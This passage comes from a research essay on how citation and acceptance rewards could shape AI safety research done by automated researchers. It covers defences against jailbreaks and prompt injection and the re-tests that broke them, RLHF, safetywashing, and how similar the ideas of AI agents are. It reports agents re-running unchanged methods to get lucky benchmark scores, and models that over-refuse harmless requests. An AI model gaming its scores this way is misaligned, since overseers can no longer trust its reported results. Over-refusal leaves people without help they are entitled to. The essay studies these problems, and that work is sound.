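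The conferences did not become easier to get into. According to Huang, ICLR's submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, while its acceptance rate stayed between 26% and 33%. Most of the growth in safety papers must therefore have come from more people submitting them. If safety had moved from the lowest to the highest acceptance rate that Xu and colleagues found for any topic, its share of accepted papers would have grown 2.5-fold, but it grew 25-fold.

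Many of these people work outside the dedicated safety organisations, and safety papers no longer depend mainly on a small community that is paid to write them. The record's compilers searched the papers for links to listed safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers they could search from 2026. They estimate that they missed about 10% of the affiliations, which is too few to change the result.

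Some of the growth may come from the field's move to language models rather than from greater interest in safety. Silva's rules count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research but a similar attack on a language model as safety research, so the move turned more ordinary robustness work into safety work by definition. Chalkidis and Søgaard estimate that generative AI grew from 15% of papers in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. That is a little over threefold, compared with a sixfold rise for safety in the accepted record, so the move probably explains only part of the growth.

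Some topics grew much faster than others. In Silva's count, work on attacking or constraining models, including alignment training and safeguards, rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other topics grew while its own count barely changed, from about six papers to eight. A model that learned only from the 2025 papers would be trained on roughly 50 interpretability papers for every one on agent foundations. It would also learn that safety papers normally report scores, since 94% of those in Silva's count rely on automated metrics and only about 1% include studies of people.

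## Defences against attack: problems that come with a score

About a quarter of the accepted safety papers are about attacking or defending models. Older work mostly concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Newer work concentrates on language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for the user.

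Papers on these problems usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test set that work. If 60 out of 400 attacks get through, the rate is 15%, and a new defence that lets 20 through lowers it to 5%. This makes defence a clear example of a benchmarkable problem, one where researchers can show progress as a number on an agreed test.

### What a shared test does for the reward

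A shared test raises all three factors in the expected reward. An automated researcher can run it after every change, and it has a result to write up as soon as its rate drops below the best published one. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) credits this kind of fast, reliable checking for machine learning's rapid progress in competitive programming, mathematics and code generation. Reviewers can see that 5% is better than 15% without being experts on the defence. Anyone who later claims an improvement has to compare it with earlier work and so cites the benchmark, the attacks in it and the defences it beats.

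Such comparisons were difficult before researchers had a shared test. Earlier papers on automated attacks used at least nine different evaluation setups, according to *HarmBench* (2024), which is now a common test of whether language models refuse harmful requests.

Citations probably don't go equally to everyone who improves the score. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that jailbreak research has become another ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. The post, on ICLR Blogposts, describes the typical paper as a variant of a known attack that works 5% more often on models already known to be vulnerable. It adds that researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its slightly better successors. So a small improvement is easy to finish and compare, but the original may keep most of the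 citations. A reward based mainly on acceptance would therefore encourage small improvements more than one based mainly on citations would.

Some of Rando's colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people would achieve more on less crowded problems.

### What happened when other people ran the tests

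*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. These were nearly all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on the same flaw, which made standard attacks fail without making the network robust. The group defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had set. The other two trained the network on attacked examples, and the better of them still classified 47% of attacked images correctly.

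Other re-tests found much the same. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 models from recent papers at leading venues. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than 10%. By then researchers knew to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had given them a checklist. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks.

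The problem continued when the field moved to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, the attack success rate was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% with the new attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another 2025 re-test, in which eight published defences against prompt injection all failed more than half the time.

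*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks. Some of the increase over fixed attacks may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable.

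### What acceptance rewarded

The ICLR 2018 papers passed peer review with good scores on tests that their authors had chosen and run. For seven of the nine, those scores did not show that the defence was robust. Acceptance therefore rewarded good scores, which were easier to produce than robustness.

This doesn't require dishonesty. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. The true attack success rate is that of the best possible attack, so if researchers spend another week attacking their own defence, they can raise the measured rate, which makes the paper look worse, but never lower it. An automated researcher that designs both the defence and its test could learn to test less thoroughly because drafts with weaker tests scored better. Nobody has run that experiment, but human authors face the same incentive.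 A judge that reads only abstracts would be even less likely than a reviewer to notice a weak test.

Nobody re-tested a matching set of rejected defences, which might have failed even more often, so the re-tests don't show that peer review was useless. A defence that a determined expert can break may still stop most ordinary attacks. Except in the ICLR 2018 study, which covered almost a whole class of papers, the re-testers chose which defences to test, so 12 failures out of 12 is not an estimate of how often published defences fail.

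The scores can also be hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements with low validity. Part of the difficulty is that researchers usually rely on another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe how a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the grader can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the grader misses.

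### The case for keeping score

We know about these failures because the papers stated precisely the conditions under which their defences were supposed to work. Athalye and colleagues could therefore show that a defence failed under those conditions, whereas a vaguer claim might have gone unrefuted for years.

The re-tests also earned recognition. ICML published the 2018 study, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still cites both it and the 2020 re-test of thirteen defences. So a recognition reward would favour re-tests as well as defences with flattering scores, and it could teach an automated researcher that breaking defences is worthwhile. Re-testing also gives the researcher a clear score.

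*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) later improved testing with a public leaderboard that runs the same strong attacks on every image classifier. It has tested more than 120 models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones and found that the newest robust models lose less accuracy on normal images than early ones did, though the loss is still substantial.

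But the correction comes late and does not cancel the original reward. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, argue that conferences have no robust process for correcting mistakes in the papers they accept. Citation counts also include refutations, so each re-test adds a citation to every defence it breaks. Re-testing also depends on few people. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the 2018 re-test, the 2020 re-test of thirteen defences and the 2025 re-test.

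Nasr and colleagues think adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse today than the testing of image classifiers was a decade ago, because many papers reuse fixed lists of old attacks.

The critics mostly want better scores, not fewer. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the lack of progress on a focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. They recommend splitting the problem into smaller parts that researchers can measure properly. Rando and colleagues also recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific work, but admit that even the old problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved after ten years. They also present the opposing view that researchers have deliberately moved on from toy problems to real security, which is messier.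 If that view is right, a reward that favours clean scores would draw effort back to toy problems.

### Automated researchers on ten measured failures

AI agents are already good at improving this kind of score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would fix ten faults in small language models. Two were vulnerability to jailbreaks and to prompt injections. The others were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) and concealing uncertainty.

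Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

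share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.90 would have closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although the ordinary average would be 50%. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

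According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods helped in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that, on average, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' best method, which scored 20% better.

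Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of beating the best human idea, for example, at least one of 150 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

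The study does support the claim that agents can try many methods cheaply when each attempt gets a score. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150. There was no clear difference between 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they did not.

The agents also had much less freedom than researchers writing a conference paper. They could not choose the benchmarks, see the test questions or decide which result to report. These restrictions mattered because methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper could not have noticed this. Unless the developer imposed similar rules, an automated researcher rewarded for acceptance could choose its own benchmarks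 and report its luckiest run.

Even these tests were milder than the re-tests of published defences. The simulated conversations lasted at most five turns, whereas Nasr and colleagues used heavily tuned attacks and a contest with more than 500 participants. The agents' fixes for jailbreaks and prompt injections might not stop attacks that strong.

The agents in this study were rewarded for a benchmark score, not recognition, and people had chosen the ten faults, partly because other researchers had already studied them widely. The study therefore doesn't show which problems the agents would have picked. It also doesn't compare these agents with agents working on problems that have no score, so it shows that they do well where a measure exists, but not that they would fail elsewhere. Other recent successes have the same limit. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that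 lowers measured failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, which is also a task where each attempt gets a score.

Chen and colleagues first released their study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". They warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, or were too minor in weaker models, which leaves agents with "nothing to hill-climb against". They suggest automating benchmark creation too, with a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. A recognition reward might well encourage automated researchers to build such tests, because every later paper that uses one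 has to cite it, but someone would still have to notice the failure first.

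## Training on human preferences: safety work that also makes models more capable

A better way to train a model on people's preferences has a wider audience than a better defence against jailbreaks, because it interests anyone who builds a chatbot. Most preference training developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was first proposed as a way to make AI systems safe. Preference training is part of alignment training, the second-largest topic in the accepted record.

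### From safety proposal to standard practice

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They wanted a way to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores match people's choices:

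chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as the reward. Tong and colleagues train their judge and idea generator in much the same way, using citations in place of people's choices.

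People prefer answers that are correct and clear as well as polite and harmless. The reward model learns all of these preferences together, so the training can make a model both more useful and better behaved. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and other developers adopted it too. By one count, the number of arXiv papers matching search terms for RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The count is only a proxy for adoption, and language model research as a whole grew in those years, but a 71-fold rise suggests that RLHF had become a standard tool for people with no particular interest in safety.

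### What a second audience does to the reward

ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers and about 11,000 others in 2026. Suppose two earlier papers would reduce risk by the same amount, and only these conference papers could cite them. The first is useful only for safety, and 2% of the safety papers cite it, so it gets about 20 citations. The second gets the same 20 from safety papers, but it also helps train more capable models, so 0.5% of the other papers cite it too. This adds about 55 citations, for a total of about 75.

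The second paper has almost four times as many citations, although only 0.5% of researchers outside safety cited it. If these are yearly counts, Kale and colleagues' judge would ideally give the papers rewards of 3.75 and 5. When the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap between them is 0.25. At β = 0.1, that gap would shift an even split of effort to 92% for the paper with two audiences and 8% for the other.

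The citation rates are invented, but the difference in audience size is real. It probably also affects acceptance, because most reviewers at these conferences don't work on safety and can more easily see why a generally useful method matters.

### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how much models' scores on safety benchmarks improve simply because the models are more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

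They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model:

capability score = w₁ × score on test 1 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

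This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores. Among the listed examples, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

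| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a grader model prefers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
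| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

This comparison uses two tests of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, as proxies for alignment. The ranking of models on each preference test resembles the general capability ranking about as much as two capability tests resemble each other. The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%. A laboratory could do better on either preference test by training a larger model, without any new idea about alignment.

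Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Most of the other benchmarks measured a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. The correlation for WMDP is negative almost by design, because the benchmark gives lower scores to models with more knowledge.

### What later studies found

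The models in that study are now more than two years old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found similarly mixed results. Benchmarks for ethics and bias correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. Benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability. These patterns held for models released both before and after October 2024.

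One example is BBQ, a bias test that asks questions such as which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong when the text doesn't say. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models.

Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need several turns of conversation or human graders, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The figures most relevant to preference training therefore seem not to have been directly replicated yet.

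Models trained with more compute tend to score lower on honesty when the test separates it from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts a model under pressure to say something false, then asks it about the same fact neutrally to find out what it believes. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is correct. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

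For agents, it is still unclear whether greater capability goes with more safety or less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score. This score correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the second comparison was expanded from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks went from +0.08 to +0.34. Either change could be due to chance. The 2024 study, by contrast, had found negative correlations on its jailbreak tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmark teams report early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more, but it did not verify those reports.

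The later work therefore supports the general finding that some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, but it gives less reason to trust the exact figure for any one benchmark, or even whether that figure is positive or negative.

### Is it bad to help with both?

One could argue that none of this is a problem, because developers are much more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves the product, and a method can't protect anyone unless developers use it. Developers used RLHF in so many chatbots because it made them better to use. If rewarding automated researchers for acceptance and citations led to more methods like RLHF, it might do more good than rewarding pure safety work that developers ignore.

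The opposing worry is that such work speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano debated this with a critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The critic thought that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had about the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano thought ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that ChatGPT's release brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

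The critic later pointed to Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Another commenter guessed that Sydney had been through ordinary training without RLHF.

If Christiano is right that others would have done the work, RLHF research did less harm than the critic thinks, but also less good. Whether or not he is right, commercial developers already have a strong reason to look for methods that make models more useful, so an automated researcher working on these methods will often duplicate what companies would do anyway. Christiano does not think that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment.

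### A benchmark can follow capability while a method adds safety

More capable models tend to score better on a benchmark that is highly correlated with capability, but a method may raise the score without making a model more capable. Suppose a new training method raises one model's score on TruthfulQA from 60% to 75% while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge stay the same. The improvement is hard to dismiss as a capability gain, even though TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2% with capability across models.

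A benchmark that doesn't correlate with capability can still be a bad measure of safety, a caveat Ren and colleagues apply to their own low correlations.

Researchers can separate the effect of a method from the effect of a larger model or longer training by testing the same model with and without the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B, changing the network's activations while it wrote its answers. The model's honesty score on MASK was 53.6% without the changes and between 75.5% and 81.2% with them, depending on the technique.

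A recognition reward is largely the same whether a higher score came from safety or capability. A judge that predicts citations would treat the two differently only if citing researchers care about the difference.

### Subtracting what capability predicts

A developer could try to correct the reward by paying only for the part of a safety result that capability doesn't predict. For a method tested on one model, the simplest version is:

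adjusted gain = change in safety score − slope × change in capability score

The slope is the number of safety points that usually come with one more point of capability, estimated from existing models. If the slope is 2, a method that raises safety by 10 points and capability by 3 has an adjusted gain of 4 (10 − 2 × 3). A method that raises safety by 6 points and leaves capability unchanged has an adjusted gain of 6, so it now receives a larger reward.

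Desai and colleagues suggest that future work remove the main capability component from benchmark scores, and Wang and colleagues did something similar with ranks. Both groups wanted to know what benchmarks measure, and nobody seems to have used the idea to reward an automated researcher.

Such a researcher could exploit the formula in at least two ways. With a slope of 2, a method that leaves safety unchanged but lowers capability by 3 points also gets an adjusted gain of 6, so the researcher would be rewarded as much for making the model worse as for making it safer. Chen and colleagues' evaluator would block this, because it rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities. On benchmarks where safety usually falls as capability rises, such as those for sycophancy, the slope is negative. If it is −2, a method that raises capability by 3 points and does nothing for safety again gains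 6, so the correction would reward the capability work it was meant to discount. A developer could treat negative slopes as zero, but then a method that stops sycophancy from growing with capability would get no credit for doing so.

The slope is also hard to estimate. R-Judge tests whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues found that the share of safe records a model recognised correlated with its score on a knowledge test at 0.85 across their first nine models, but at only 0.16 across twenty. R-Judge's official score correlated with the same test at 0.76 across those twenty models. So the size of the correction would depend on which models the developer included and which score it used.

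In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), capability scores rise steeply with release date, so the analysis adjusts for date. Newer models have probably also had better safety training. If so, capability would appear to predict some safety gains that came from earlier safety research, and the formula would subtract those gains from the credit for similar work.

Grading errors can distort the slope in either direction. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts failed attempts as safe, which makes weak models look safer than they are. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice questions until it answered even safety prompts with single letters. An automatic grader marked many of those meaningless answers as unsafe.

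Even if the slope were exactly right, the correction would undervalue methods that improve safety by making models more capable. For example, a model that understands instructions better will delete the wrong files less often. The formula would subtract much of that benefit, even though it is real.

Safety scores still reflect several different traits after capability is subtracted. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) needed three factors to describe how 134 models differed on eight safety benchmarks. One factor was strictness in refusing requests, which was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A reward based only on the first kind of test could therefore favour models that refuse too much, even after capability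 is removed.

### Building the correction into the measure

Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, because researchers tend to drop rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. Their example is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement term

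A lower Brier score is better. If a model always gives the same confidence, the refinement term is its chance of being right times its chance of being wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 99% confidence is overconfident, but it scores about 0.0016 + 0.0475 = 0.049. The second model scores better because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

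Even with a better measure, a paper on calibration error can attract citations from people who want more capable models. A developer could correct for that by counting only citations from other safety papers, which would give both papers in the earlier example 20 citations. The result would depend heavily on who decides what counts as a safety paper, given how little Silva's classification overlapped with Roytburg and Miller's. Counting this way would also ignore adoption outside the field, which is how RLHF had most of its effect.

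All the benchmark corrections require an existing safety score. In their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues left out transparency, the detection of unusual inputs and the search for hidden backdoors because these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

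## Interpretability: how a popular topic grows more popular

When Ren and colleagues looked for safety benchmarks in 2024, they found no well-established one for transparency, the goal of interpretability research. Interpretability had nonetheless overtaken adversarial robustness in 2023 as the largest safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences.

A keyword count of arXiv papers also shows the growth. It covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour, and two common methods. Probing trains a small classifier to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people can often make sense of the features. The count rose from about 34 papers in 2020 to 81 in 2022, 257 in 2024 and 657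 in 2025. (The accepted record also has 657 interpretability papers, but that is a coincidence.)

Safety research as a whole grew about as fast. Between 2021 and 2025, the count of interpretability papers rose 9.5-fold, while a similar count of all safety papers rose 10.9-fold, from 351 to 3,813. Interpretability grew more slowly than the field until 2024, then faster in 2025. The comparison is rough because the two searches use different terms, but much of the rise in interpretability papers may have little to do with interpretability itself.

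### How popularity turns into citations

A popular topic has many authors who could cite a new paper, but those authors also write papers that compete for the same citations. If authors cite only last year's papers on their own topic, then:

average citations per paper = citations each new paper makes × (new papers / last year's papers)

Suppose that each of the 657 interpretability papers counted in 2025 cited five of the 257 counted in 2024. The 2024 papers would average 12.8 citations (5 × 657 / 257). If the topic had stayed the same size, the average would be 5, however large the topic was, and if it had halved, the average would be 2.5. The average depends on the topic's growth rather than its size, so a reward based on average citations would favour growing topics, including small ones.

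A topic's size still limits how many citations a single paper can get. If eight papers on a topic appear in a year, they can give an earlier paper at most eight citations, while a paper on a large topic might get hundreds. When β is small, training depends more on a problem's best-scoring ideas than on its average score, so these rare, highly cited papers push training toward large topics.

Popularity also makes papers easier to finish. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained sparse autoencoders, so researchers can study a model's features without paying to train their own. Earlier papers supply baselines. Conferences can find reviewers who know the methods and already accept that the question is worth asking. But those reviewers can also recognise a minor variation on earlier work, and acceptance rates can fall as more papers are submitted on a topic,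 as they did for test-time scaling.

### What happens in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. It treated each of the 241 subjects in the Web of Science, a citation database, as a field, and examined how citation patterns changed with the number of papers published in a field in a year.

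The most-cited papers kept their rankings more consistently in larger fields. The predicted rank correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% at 100,000. New papers in large fields also tended to extend earlier work. Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if more later papers cited it alone than cited it together with the work it built on. The predicted share of disruptive papers fell from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 13% at 100,000.

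One proposed explanation is that overloaded reviewers and readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors learn to connect their ideas to famous papers. Even experienced researchers cited the best-known papers more as their field grew.

Interpretability alone is smaller than the fields in this study, but safety papers have to compete within machine learning as a whole, which is large. A busy reviewer can see more quickly how another paper on sparse autoencoders fits in than how a paper on a problem with no well-known papers does. In the same data, a new paper in a large field was less likely ever to reach the top 0.1% by citations, which gives an ambitious researcher a reason to avoid crowded fields.

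The data show a correlation, and causation could run the other way. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that a small field might explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. They did find an effect of field size even after accounting for the passage of time.

Unusual work also takes longer to collect citations. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. Only 11% of articles had any new combination. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds than comparable articles of being among the most-cited 1%, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%.

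But in their first three years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, a measure based on a journal's average citations. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. The newest papers in Kale and colleagues' training data had only 15 months to collect citations, so a judge trained on such recent papers would probably undervalue novel work.

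This measure of novelty applies only loosely to machine learning, because researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences, and a paper on a popular topic can also be novel. Still, papers tend to get more early citations when researchers in their field already know how to use the work.

### Many copies of one researcher

People have reasons to leave a crowded topic, since someone else may publish first and the easy questions run out. A fixed judge can't account for crowding. Tong and colleagues' judge, for example, is given only the two ideas it compares. If an automated researcher proposed a thousand similar papers on sparse autoencoders, the judge would score the thousandth as highly as the first, even though that paper would add much less.

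Human researchers also differ in training, colleagues and taste, while copies of one model share most of their preferences. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* gives the most detailed evidence that even different models propose similar kinds of ideas. For each of 11,683 published papers, nine models received the titles and abstracts of about six earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and each model then proposed its own idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, also sorted all the human and generated ideas by the kind of research gap they tried to fill.

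Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The gap was larger for papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, at 14.0% against 58.7% to 82.3%. Letting Qwen3-8B think before answering widened the gap, raising its overall share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1%. When written from the same earlier papers, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an embedding similarity of 0.83 to each other, but only 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

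Because everyone started from the same papers, these results show how models frame ideas, not which topics they would choose. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* also found that the two models used concepts related to adversarial robustness more often than people did and concepts related to internal representations less often, which is a small hint against a rush into interpretability.

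Models seem to cluster when they can choose what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the literature up to 2025 in four areas of computer science and write research proposals. Their diversity score is roughly the share of a proposal's parts, such as its problem and approach, that don't appear in any similar proposal. Human papers from 2026 scored 84% to 88%, depending on the area. Proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored only 13% to 19% when the agents chose freely.

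Diversity was no higher, at 10% to 17%, when agents could see how common each task and method was in recent papers. It rose to between 52% and 63% when the experimenters assigned topics and let agents read one another's proposals. Llama 4 Scout showed the same pattern at higher levels of diversity. So telling an automated researcher that a topic is crowded may not be enough to make it choose another, at least if nothing rewards it for doing so. However, none of the four areas was alignment.

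Using several models widens the range of ideas only a little. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas with five language models and five agent designs. They measured breadth as the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas in the same area, which was 0.554 for generated ideas and 0.599 for human papers. Pairs of ideas from different models averaged 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap.

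But the generated ideas did not cluster around the most fashionable work. The human papers most similar to them had fewer citations than human follow-ups to the same literature. The ideas also covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords, compared with 36.5% for the human follow-ups. Untrained agents thus produce similar ideas without being especially good at following human fashion. A citation reward would teach them to follow it, but nothing in the reward would make their ideas more varied.

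### A model of the loop

If automated researchers write a large share of papers, they also supply many of the citations used to train the next judge. A simplified model with invented numbers shows what could happen.

Suppose two topics are equally important and automated researchers write 100 papers per round. Every paper cites ten papers from the previous round, all on its own topic. Developers then train a new judge on those citations and use it to retrain the latest version of the researcher, which writes the next round. The first round is split evenly between the topics, but by chance the second has 55 papers on topic A and 45 on topic B.

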